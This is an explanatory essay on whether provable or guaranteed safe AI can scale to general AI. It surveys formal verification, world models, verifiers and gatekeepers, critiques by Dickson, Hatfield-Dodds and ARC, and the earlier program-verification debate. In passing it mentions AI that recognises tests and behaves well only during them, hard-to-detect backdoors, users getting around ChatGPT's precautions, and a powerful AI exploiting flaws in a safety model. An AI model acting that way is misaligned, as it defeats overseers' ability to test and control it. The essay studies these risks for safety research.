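# Can provable safety scale to general AI? The arguments for and against

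## The proposal and the dispute in outline

Provable safety is a line of AI research whose supporters want any claim that a powerful AI system is safe to rest on mathematical proof, not only on test results. It uses the tools of formal verification, a branch of computer science in which people prove that a precisely described system has a stated property in every case the description allows. Engineers have long used formal verification on chip designs and other small, critical components. The dispute is over whether it can work for general AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work and that act in a world nobody has fully described. Advocates think it can, and some think no other approach is enough. Critics answer that the proofs will prove the wrong property, rest on a model that does not match the world, cost too much, or come too late.

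### Testing and proof

A tester can check a program that adds two whole numbers in binary by running it on some pairs of numbers and comparing the results with the known sums. If each number may have up to 32 binary digits, there are 2^64 possible pairs, about 18 billion billion. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need nearly 600 years to get through them, so the tester checks only a sample. A faulty version that loses the carry out of its thirtieth digit would pass every test on numbers below 500 million.

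A prover reasons about the program's text instead of its runs. The program moves through the digits from right to left. At each place it adds the two digits and any carry, writes down one digit and passes a new carry to the left. The prover shows that, at every stage, the digits written so far and the waiting carry together equal the sum of the parts of the two numbers already read. This is true before the first step because everything is zero. If it is true after one step, it is also true after the next, because the two new digits plus the old carry always equal the newly written digit plus twice the new carry. It is therefore true at the end for every pair of numbers of any length. For the faulty version, the argument fails at the thirtieth digit.

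Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has used this task to show how proof might extend to software that no human wrote. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described how he and Ziming Liu trained a small neural network to add in binary. The network added perfectly, but nobody could tell what method it had learned. An automated tool then extracted the method as ordinary Python code, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark acknowledged that this is a toy example.

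A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. The adder's specification is "the output equals the sum of the inputs". People write specifications and proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step mechanically. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof of this kind also covers the odd cases that no tester thought of. A proof can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. According to Tegmark, a complete checker for one proof language, Metamath, takes about 350 lines of Python. Much of the advocates' case depends on proofs being easier to check than to find, because a person who understands the specification and the checker doesn't need to follow the proof or trust the AI that found it.

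Until recently, the labour of finding proofs kept formal verification out of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream, but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that systems described this way still have bugs. Machines can now prove a good deal about ordinary programs, but it is much less clear whether anyone can state the safety of a general AI in terms as definite as those used for the adder.

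### From programs to systems that act

The adder's specification covers only inputs and outputs, but harm comes from what an output causes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for a world model and a verifier in addition to a specification. The world model is a mathematical description of how actions affect the environment. The verifier produces or checks evidence that the specification holds in the world model.

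Their example of a self-driving car illustrates each part. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules. The world model is a set of scenarios, with descriptions of the car's other components, nearby vehicles and people, the road layout and the weather. Much of this is probabilistic, and some of it comes from data instead of from experts. The verifier has to show that the car follows the rules throughout those scenarios. Because real conditions may not match the model, a runtime monitor compares sensor data with the model's assumptions. When the two disagree, it triggers a backup system with a shorter list of safety rules.

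### What advocates object to in current practice

AI companies mostly support their safety claims with evaluations, which are structured tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and with red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that these methods find real faults, which a developer can then fix or treat as a reason to stop. They object that a clean result does not quantify the remaining danger. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day. In the extreme case, someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

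More testing has limited value, because every inference from a test assumes that the conditions of use resemble those of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate in the same setting is probably below one per million miles. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start to bully them, that estimate no longer holds, even though the car has not changed. A general AI makes this problem worse because it may change the world it works in, and because it may recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

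The same paper offers bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of engineering theory and of publishing failure rates, but weaker evidence for formal proof, since structural engineers work with estimates and tolerances.

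Other advocates put the objection more bluntly. Dalrymple introduces his research programme on the website of ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, by saying that "promising test results aren't enough" when the stakes are high. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the 2024 authors, goes further in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, saying that developers who do their job right should have systems that are safe by construction and need no testing.

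### The two founding papers

Tegmark and Omohundro published *Provably safe systems*, the first of the two papers that set the terms of the debate, in September 2023. They call proof "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their premise is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Under their proposal, AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms and write them as proof-carrying code, which George Necula first proposed in the 1990s. Each such program comes with a machine-checkable proof of its compliance. Graphics chips, drones, DNA synthesisers and other sensitive machines would not run or act without a valid proof. The deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, which look too messy inside to verify. A global industry standard would bind everyone who supplies powerful hardware, and Tegmark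 and Omohundro compare it to the rule that a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a medicine.

Tegmark and Omohundro base the word "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way. They allow that an infrastructure could be provably safe even if nobody had written out or checked the proof, but people would then have to rely on it without a guarantee, in a setting where an adversary can manufacture evidence.

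The 2024 paper has seventeen authors: Dalrymple and sixteen others, among them Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It gives the family of approaches its name, guaranteed safe AI, and a definition. A system belongs to the family if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a specification and a verifier jointly produce, under three conditions:

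- The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative assurance relative to the world model, which may be a full proof or something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of failure.
- The world model covers all future effects of the system that bear on the specification, and where feasible errs on the side of allowing too much.

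This definition requires that the verifier can certify the system or its outputs, regardless of how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. Some versions add a gatekeeper, a trusted component that lets an output affect the world only if a proof about that output passes verification.

Both papers argue that tests alone cannot justify trust in the most dangerous systems, but they give proof different roles. The 2023 paper accepts only one route to safety, which would require rebuilding a large part of the world's computing. Dalrymple and colleagues' abstract argues that their approach is necessary, while their conclusion says only that it may be. They accept that guarantees might come another way, for instance by extracting a readable set of rules from a neural network and proving things about those rules directly. They want a portfolio of research that includes less demanding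 methods such as red-teaming. They also think partial results, such as tamper-proof sensors, remote kill switches and AI chips that work only in permitted places, would be worth having even if the most ambitious version fails. Their examples range from translating C programs into Rust, through household robots and medical diagnosis, to an AI that designs schemes for stabilising the climate.

That range makes the argument hard for outsiders to follow. An objection may rule out the climate planner without applying to the code translator, and a working code translator would be little evidence that anyone could control a superhuman AI.

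### Who is arguing

Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, has written on the subject since 2013 and takes the strictest position, that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely unsafe. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) presented the first paper to a wider audience. In *Provably Safe AI*, a second talk with that title, Tegmark (2025) urged developers to abandon plans to deploy their most powerful networks and instead use them for "vericoding", in which an AI writes a program together with a machine-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification.

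David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA. He is now its technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has taken over as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The thinking behind the programme has also changed since 2024, as Ammann acknowledges in the second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann defends a narrower claim than Omohundro does. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but says that it may fail and would not solve all of AI risk. She thinks it suits fields with solid science behind them, such as power grids and supply chains, but does not think it is a promising way to build a safe chatbot.

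The most detailed critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world, so strong guarantees against the major AI threats will not arrive in the near term. He still expects formal verification to make self-driving cars safer and to keep bugs out of the software that runs power plants and waterworks.

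Zac Hatfield-Dodds works at the AI company Anthropic, though he speaks for himself on this. He was halfway through a PhD on software testing and verification when he joined, and he maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety methods, but objects to papers that over-claim. In a comment under Ammann's defence, he recalls that he attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and was offered co-authorship. He declined because he does not believe the core claims, and the published paper acknowledges his feedback instead.

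His comment also says he is most irritated in this debate by how advocates present provable safety as a method for closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether it is feasible, but as essential for near-future AI in general when discussing why it is important. He adds that these are often different advocates. Ammann and Omohundro do differ in this way, so it matters who is making each claim.

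### What a guarantee needs

A proof can protect people from a general AI only if seven requirements are met, and critics have found problems with each.

1. A meaning: what exactly "provable" and "guaranteed" assert, a matter on which computer scientists were already quarrelling in the 1970s.
2. A specification that captures what people mean by "safe".
3. A world model close enough to the world, or cautious enough about it, for a proof to carry over.
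4. A gate that keeps the AI's outputs from taking effect until a proof about them checks.
5. A checker, and hardware beneath it, that deserve trust.
6. Proofs and models that people can afford, early enough to matter.
7. Companies and governments willing to adopt the result while their competitors may not.

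## What "provable" and "guaranteed" claim

Any proof about an AI system is a proof about a description of that system and its surroundings. The formal definition of guaranteed safety by Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, does not include the real world. The AI's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. The world model lists, for each state and action, the probability distributions that might govern what happens next. The specification scores each pairing of a policy with a world model between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that score. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls in a permitted range.

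Such a guarantee is therefore always conditional. The system meets its specification if the world model holds and the trusted base works. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a checked proof to be valid and apply to the running system, such as the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. Even the binary adder depends on the trusted base, because a damaged chip can output a wrong sum while running a correct program. The self-driving car also depends on the world model. If the model assumes that pedestrians never run faster than a certain speed, the proof does not cover a street where someone does.

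Advocates acknowledge this condition. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so a regulator can challenge them. Test results such as the million safe miles are conditional too.

### Grades of evidence

"Guaranteed" does not always mean "proved". Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. The table applies their scale to an adder for numbers of up to 32 bits.

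| Level | What the verifier does | Example: the adder |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Runs tests: ad hoc, then standardised, then randomly generated from a template | A million random pairs all give the right sum |
| 4–5 | Fuzzes: a tool picks new inputs in the light of earlier responses and, at level 5, of the program's internal states | The tool makes every carry switch on and off and finds no error |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever | No error so far, with no figure for what remains |
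| 8 | Searches with a known rate of coverage | After a year at a billion pairs a second, 0.17% of all pairs are known to be correct |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A machine-checked proof covers every pair |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The argument about carries, written out on a page |

The paper says that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but its definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. A verifier that would eventually find every fault may have found none by release.

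A claim can be both probabilistic and proven. A specification can set a tolerated frequency of accidents, and a machine-checked proof can establish that the probability of breaking a rule is below one in a million. Engineers also get bounds by combining failure rates. If a car's camera and laser scanner each miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and they fail independently, then both miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million times. If fog blinds both sensors, their failures are not independent and the bound no longer holds.

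The grades differ most when somebody wants the system to fail. Suppose a saboteur alters the adder so that it gets one pair of numbers wrong. A billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of including that pair. If every test passes, the tester could honestly report, with 95% confidence, that the adder fails on fewer than three random inputs in a billion. The saboteur can still make it fail every time by entering that pair. A failure rate therefore means little without knowing who or what chooses the inputs. This is the best reason for wanting a proof that covers all of them.

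### Adding the doubt about the model

A proof can bring the probability of failure within the model as low as anyone likes, but this does not bring the probability of harm down to the same figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out why for scientific reports that assign tiny probabilities to catastrophes, such as the safety studies for the Large Hadron Collider. Such a report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that people care about has two parts:

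P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound)

For an AI system with a safety proof, let δ be the proved upper limit on the probability of harm if the world model is sound, and let ε be the probability that the model is unsound. The first product cannot exceed δ, because P(sound) is at most 1. The second cannot exceed ε, because P(harm if unsound) is at most 1. It follows that

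P(harm) ≤ δ + ε

Here "harm" means a breach of the specification. A fault in the trusted base would add a separate term, and so would a specification that omits something people care about.

If δ is one in a million and ε is 2%, the limit on total risk is 2.0001%, or about one in 50. Making δ a thousand times smaller lowers the limit to 2.0000001%, and a perfect proof, with δ at zero, lowers it to 2%. Even the perfect proof reduces the limit by only one part in 20,000, whereas halving ε, the doubt about the model, would roughly halve it.

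The 2% is illustrative but not outlandish. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they regard retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. They also identify three ways an argument can fail: inadequate theory, an inadequate model and wrong calculations. Machine-checked proof is excellent at catching wrong calculations, but it doesn't correct an inadequate theory or model.

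The inequality gives a worst case, since it treats harm as certain whenever the model is wrong. If a wrong model led to harm only one time in ten, the 2% would shrink to 0.2%. Ord and colleagues give a milder example, in which a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The worst case may be closer to the truth for a superhuman AI than for a natural hazard such as an asteroid, because an AI that searches hard for ways to reach a goal may find exactly the places where the model is wrong.

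The guarantee also weakens the longer a system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a verified policy meets its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, that lower bound is 99% over 100 steps but 37% over 10,000. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period and then verifying it again.

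Proof is still useful. If testing alone left a 10% chance of harm within a sound model, the upper limit on total risk would be 12%, and a proof would cut it to about 2%. After that, effort is better spent elsewhere. A second argument for safety can help, as Ord and colleagues point out, if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 2% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.04%. But two proofs about the same world model share its mistakes, so the second argument has to come from outside that model, for instance from trials of the real system.

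It also follows, more awkwardly for advocates, that nobody can prove ε, because no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is mistaken. People have to judge a world model by expert review, experiment and track record, which are the kinds of evidence advocates find inadequate when a company offers them for the AI itself. Judging a world model may well be easier than judging an AI, since people can read the model and it does not try to deceive them. That is a good argument for the approach, but the final assurance can still be no better than the checking of the model.

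### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, has deliberately given up on proving claims about the inside of large neural networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from ARC, explains that a proof must allow for the worst case of every interaction between a network's parts, including interactions that play no role in how the network works. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proved several lower limits on the accuracy of a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, trained on a simple algorithmic task. Checking every possible input gave the tightest limit but made the proof very long, and shorter proofs gave looser limits. ARC expects this trade-off to be unworkable for large networks.

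*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out ARC's alternative, which is to make a best guess and revise it when someone points out a reason to. A proof verifier accepts a statement, rejects it or leaves it undecided, whereas a heuristic estimator always gives a number, based on the arguments supplied so far. If it has no information about how two things are related, it treats them as independent.

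The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number below a large N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N, a count that grows without limit as N grows. Accounting for known correlations between the two events raises the estimate by about 30%. The argument gives good reason to believe that there are infinitely many twin primes, but it does not prove it.

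The same reasoning can fail badly. Applied to consecutive integers x and x + 1, it also implies, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities cover bad luck but not the discovery of an overlooked connection. In the terms of the inequality, a heuristic argument provides something like δ and leaves out ε. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have and knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect that a valid new argument will sometimes make an estimate worse.

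On the small transformer, an estimate of this kind came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits did. ARC has also proposed scoring explanations by how much coincidence they leave unexplained. In its example, a logic circuit with eight inputs outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, that is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three times in four on random inputs, cuts the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other cuts it to 23, at which point the explanation amounts to a proof.

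The safety purpose is to estimate the frequency of catastrophes too rare to appear in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that flags catastrophic outputs, and the problem of estimating how often a model would trigger it. A developer who tests a model 10,000 times will probably never see an event that happens once in a million runs. An estimate calculated from the network's weights, the numbers set during training, might still reveal the risk.

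ARC has now done this for a very simple kind of network, with plain layers and random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that starts from the known distribution of inputs and tracks an approximate distribution through each layer, without running the network. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure, with an error below 30%.

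Those networks were untrained, and the method depends on their randomness. Training creates structure, and in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* a researcher at ARC writes that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who is back as executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks that if the programme fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

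ARC's case against proof applies to proofs about what a large network will do, but not to designs in which a gatekeeper checks each output and nobody needs to look inside the network.

### The quarrel over the words

Dickson interprets advocates as saying that strong proofs can effectively guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustín Martinez Suñe objected in a comment that this is unfair to the 2024 paper, since the specification may contain probabilities and the verifier may provide a bound instead of a full proof. Ammann likewise calls the choice between total certainty and mere estimates a false one.

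Both sides can quote advocates in support. In the talk that featured the adder, Tegmark says he means "provable" in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. A few minutes later he proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks "at least" quantitative safety bounds, which he compares to the known percentage of patients who suffer side effects from a drug. Drug companies get that percentage from trials on people, so it is a test result, a kind of evidence that ranks near the bottom of the 2024 scale. Even the claim about physics assumes that current theory holds and that the device is built as described.

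Dickson's answer to Martinez Suñe is stronger than his original criticism. He grants that the 2024 paper discusses probabilities, but says that the results people are excited about need to be very close to certain, because an adversary will exploit any remaining chance of failure. A DNA synthesiser that makes a pathogen on 1% of attempts offers little protection, since an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of success if the attempts are independent. He also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one with almost 100%, and he invites counterexamples.

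Cryptography shows that the risk need not be zero. Any guess at a random 128-bit key could succeed, but the chance is so small that nobody worries about it. Dickson is right, though, that safety against a determined attacker requires a tiny total risk, and the total includes ε. A proved bound of one in a billion does not protect against an attacker who can exploit a 2% chance that the model is wrong. This objection counts against the modest reading of "guaranteed" as much as the strong one.

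Some people who work on guaranteed safe AI dislike the name. One of them, in the discussion under Ammann's defence, describes the approach as a source of several layers of "swiss cheese", safety engineers' image for imperfect barriers whose holes do not line up, and concludes that the name is a misnomer if others agree. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitors an excellent idea but says they would be pointless if anyone believed there was a guarantee. His objection applies only to unconditional guarantees, since monitoring the world model is a sensible precaution when a guarantee depends on it. The complaint about the name is harder to dismiss, because members of the public who hear that a system is "guaranteed safe" will not know that the guarantee is conditional.

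Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, but they are not calling for provably safe AI. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the book's website, they say that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the people writing it might be wrong about how the world works. They give the example of an attack called rowhammer. A proof from the circuit diagram may show that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but the program can still change it by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically.

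Rowhammer is a counterexample to claims of certainty about a physical machine, but not to a conditional guarantee, because the attack makes the condition false. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that society should take justified risks, and that they object to an extreme danger, not to a small one that is hard to rule out. By that standard, a system with good evidence that its chance of catastrophe is at most 2% would be much safer than what they expect, though nothing they say suggests that anyone is close to building one.

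The modest reading holds up against most of these criticisms, but it weakens the claim that proof is the only path to safety. Tegmark and Omohundro reject methods that leave some chance of failure for a powerful AI to find. A guarantee that allows a chance of failure, ε, has the same problem, so its advocates have to show that their total risk is lower than other methods can achieve. That depends on how good the models and specifications are.

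## The earlier quarrel over proving programs correct, 1970s to 1990s

Computer scientists had much of this argument between 1977 and 1990, about payroll programs and microprocessors. Hopes for proving programs correct had been high. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called debugging "a mathematical disgrace" in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), a paper he had last presented in 1962. He compared it to checking a theorem by substituting numbers into it, and wanted to replace debugging with proofs that a computer could check.

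In 1967 Robert Floyd published a general method for writing such proofs. The programmer chooses points in a program and attaches to each a statement that must be true whenever execution reaches that point. The programmer then proves, for every stretch of code between two points, that if the statement at the start is true, the statement at the end will be true when execution gets there. The argument about the adder's carries has this form. Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each used the method on a small program in the 1940s, according to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989).

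### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that the hope of proving programs correct rested on a mistake about mathematics. Mathematicians almost never derive a theorem from axioms in small formal steps. They come to trust it because of what other mathematicians do with the proof. Someone who finds a proof tells colleagues about it and, if they are interested, writes it up for referees to read. Other people then rephrase it, use it in their own proofs and connect it with other fields, and some of them catch mistakes that earlier readers missed.

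Finding a mistake in a proof can take a long time. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. When an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object, they exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted towards the Americans only when a third group produced another proof supporting their result.

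De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would talk a colleague through a program proof or borrow an idea from it, because such proofs are long, shallow and tied to one program. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line package into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of formal argument, which people could only take on faith.

They also objected that specifications for real software are enormous and change all the time. The French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates to compute its payroll. Changing one line can wreck a program, so they saw no reason to expect an old proof to help with a new version. They argued that a proof that a program matches its specification is worth little unless people derived the two independently, and that in practice programmers adjust each in light of the other.

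De Millo and colleagues also worried about what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail take out its safeguards, so that when it does fail, it fails badly. Their example was Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs. Its designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough for real work, however high the stakes.

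### The replies

Edsger Dijkstra, one of the leading advocates of proof, had already answered the paper's 1977 conference version. That version, by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, predicted failure for verification "as perceived by a large segment of the computer science community", a qualification that the 1979 text dropped. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, Dijkstra complained that they had caricatured program proofs as long, ugly and boring, and then concluded that nobody would discuss them, when researchers were in fact exchanging ideas about how to write better ones. It didn't matter to Dijkstra that some simple statements have impossibly long proofs, because he saw a mathematician's job as finding the theorems that have short ones. This is a good answer for programs designed with a proof in mind, but it does not help much with a payroll program that has to handle 3,000 pay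 rates.

In November 1979 the journal Communications of the ACM printed several pages of letters under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Many readers were delighted, including a manager who was grateful to learn why he need not look out for formal proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, later known for his work on distributed systems, disagreed. He compared programmers who only test with geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on a few diagrams. Lamport wrote that a program without any demonstration of why it works is a conjecture, but he was willing to accept the ordinary, informal standards of mathematicians for that demonstration.

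The longest reply came from W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, who disputed the claim that nobody gets excited about program proofs. A colleague of his could not explain why a sorting program stops. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and moves back one place after each swap unless it is at the start of the list. Its position therefore goes both up and down. To prove that the program stops, you need a whole number that is never negative and gets smaller on every pass through the loop.

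Maurer had left and was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting all the pairs in the list that are out of order, not just neighbours. Call that count U and the position I. The number that works is

2U − I + 99

If there is no swap, I rises by one and the total falls by one. A swap lowers U by one, which takes two off the total, and the step back adds one, so the total still falls by one. At the start of the list, the program moves forward after a swap, so the total falls by three. Since I is never above 99 inside the loop, the total cannot go below zero. Maurer drove back to tell his colleague.

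De Millo and colleagues replied that this story proved their own point. They said Maurer could mull over the program because it was eleven lines long, clean and interesting, and they doubted he would do the same for a report-writing program inside an accounting package. They also wanted objective evidence that verification finds faults as well as ordinary testing does, and said that so far they had only testimonials from verifiers. Hatfield-Dodds makes much the same demand of guaranteed safe AI when he asks for a demonstration project.

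Maurer made a better argument elsewhere in his letter: a computer could do the reading. He estimated that a machine executing a million instructions a second could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, the attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours. People trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and he hoped they would come to trust a verifier in the same way. But he admitted that verification was not cost-effective when he offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, more than $40,000 in today's money.

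Other correspondents doubted that proof addressed the right problem. Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, could not recall one case in which a proof would have been useful. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments that spent 17% of their maintenance time on emergency fixes and routine debugging, and 40% on changes users had requested. Joshua Turner of Penn Mutual Life pointed out that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, about as long as the original and as likely to contain mistakes. Maurer conceded that nobody can prove what users want.

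Lamport later wrote, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor*, that the 1979 paper made some excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He objected most to the choice it offered between sensible engineering that ignored verification and a fantasy of verification that only naive proponents believed in, though he added that there had unfortunately been quite a few such proponents.

### Programs, machines and moonrise

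On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Officers at the assessment conference doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) argued that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

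In Brian Cantwell Smith's explanation, people who build a computer system first form a model of the problem, which has to leave most things out, and then write a program in terms of that model. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal, for example, rely on a model of traffic that barely includes bicycles. A correctness proof relates the program to the model. But the computer acts on the world, including everything the model omits, and Smith said there was no theory of how models relate to the world. The designers at Thule had not considered the moon, so even a program proved correct against their model would have mistaken the moon for missiles.

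In *Program verification*, James Fetzer (1988), a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, raised a different objection. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in a machine. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm but can learn how a machine will behave only from experience, which leaves some uncertainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

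Ten researchers, most of them specialists in verification or software reliability, replied to Fetzer's article in a letter printed as *Editorial Process Verification* in March 1989. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that it attacked a position nobody held, since papers on verification stated its limits carefully. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that people could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone.

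The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted Hoare's sentence without its condition, "in any given environment". Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to point this out. He added that Hoare, in a later article, declares that computers are mathematical machines but goes on to say that all the actual evidence is against this. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer was right that proof is impossible if it means the surroundings, but if it means the description, the proof is only as useful as the description is accurate.

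Barwise thought that both sides often confused a mathematical model with the thing it describes. He saw no special problem in applying mathematics to programs once the two were distinguished. Physicists predict satellite orbits with mathematics that applies only as far as their assumptions hold, and nobody calls such prediction impossible. Three verification researchers, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, had similarly argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter much in practice.

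In *Fetzer* (2019), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, gives a short counterexample in which the specification is a statement that is true whatever happens. Any real program on any real machine then meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes Fetzer's claim if taken literally, but a specification that nothing could violate doesn't protect anyone. Fetzer's point still holds for specifications that rule something out, because the proof then needs a premise about the hardware that logic alone does not supply.

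Barwise's distinction between a correct program and a correct computer system is the most useful result of the exchange for AI safety. A program is correct if the machine carries out the intended algorithm, but a system is correct only if that algorithm is the right one for its surroundings and users. Barwise thought that models of computers were already good, and that modelling a computer or the solar system was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires. Engineers know how to narrow Fetzer's gap, between program and chip, but a general AI would mostly have to cope with Smith's gap, between the model and the world.

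Fetzer (1990) later summed up the debate on an internet discussion group in terms that at least one opponent could accept. He said that formal assessment alone is enough to justify running a system when mistakes would be minor, as in a Nintendo game, but not when they would be serious, as in radiation therapy. Stuart Russell's remark that systems which are safe by construction need no testing contradicts this. Fetzer's position is stronger, because any guarantee of safety by construction is conditional.

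### The VIPER chip

While philosophers argued over proofs of correctness, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, was trying to prove a hardware design correct. Its VIPER microprocessor was deliberately simple and intended for uses such as aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. The designers described it at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates. If each level could be proved to match the one above, the gates would do what the top level required.

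Avra Cohn, of the University of Cambridge, gave a machine-generated proof in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (1987) that the top two levels of the chip's description are equivalent. The next level down divides the chip into blocks such as registers and an arithmetic unit. *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) reported a partly finished proof for that level, and nobody ever completed the verification.

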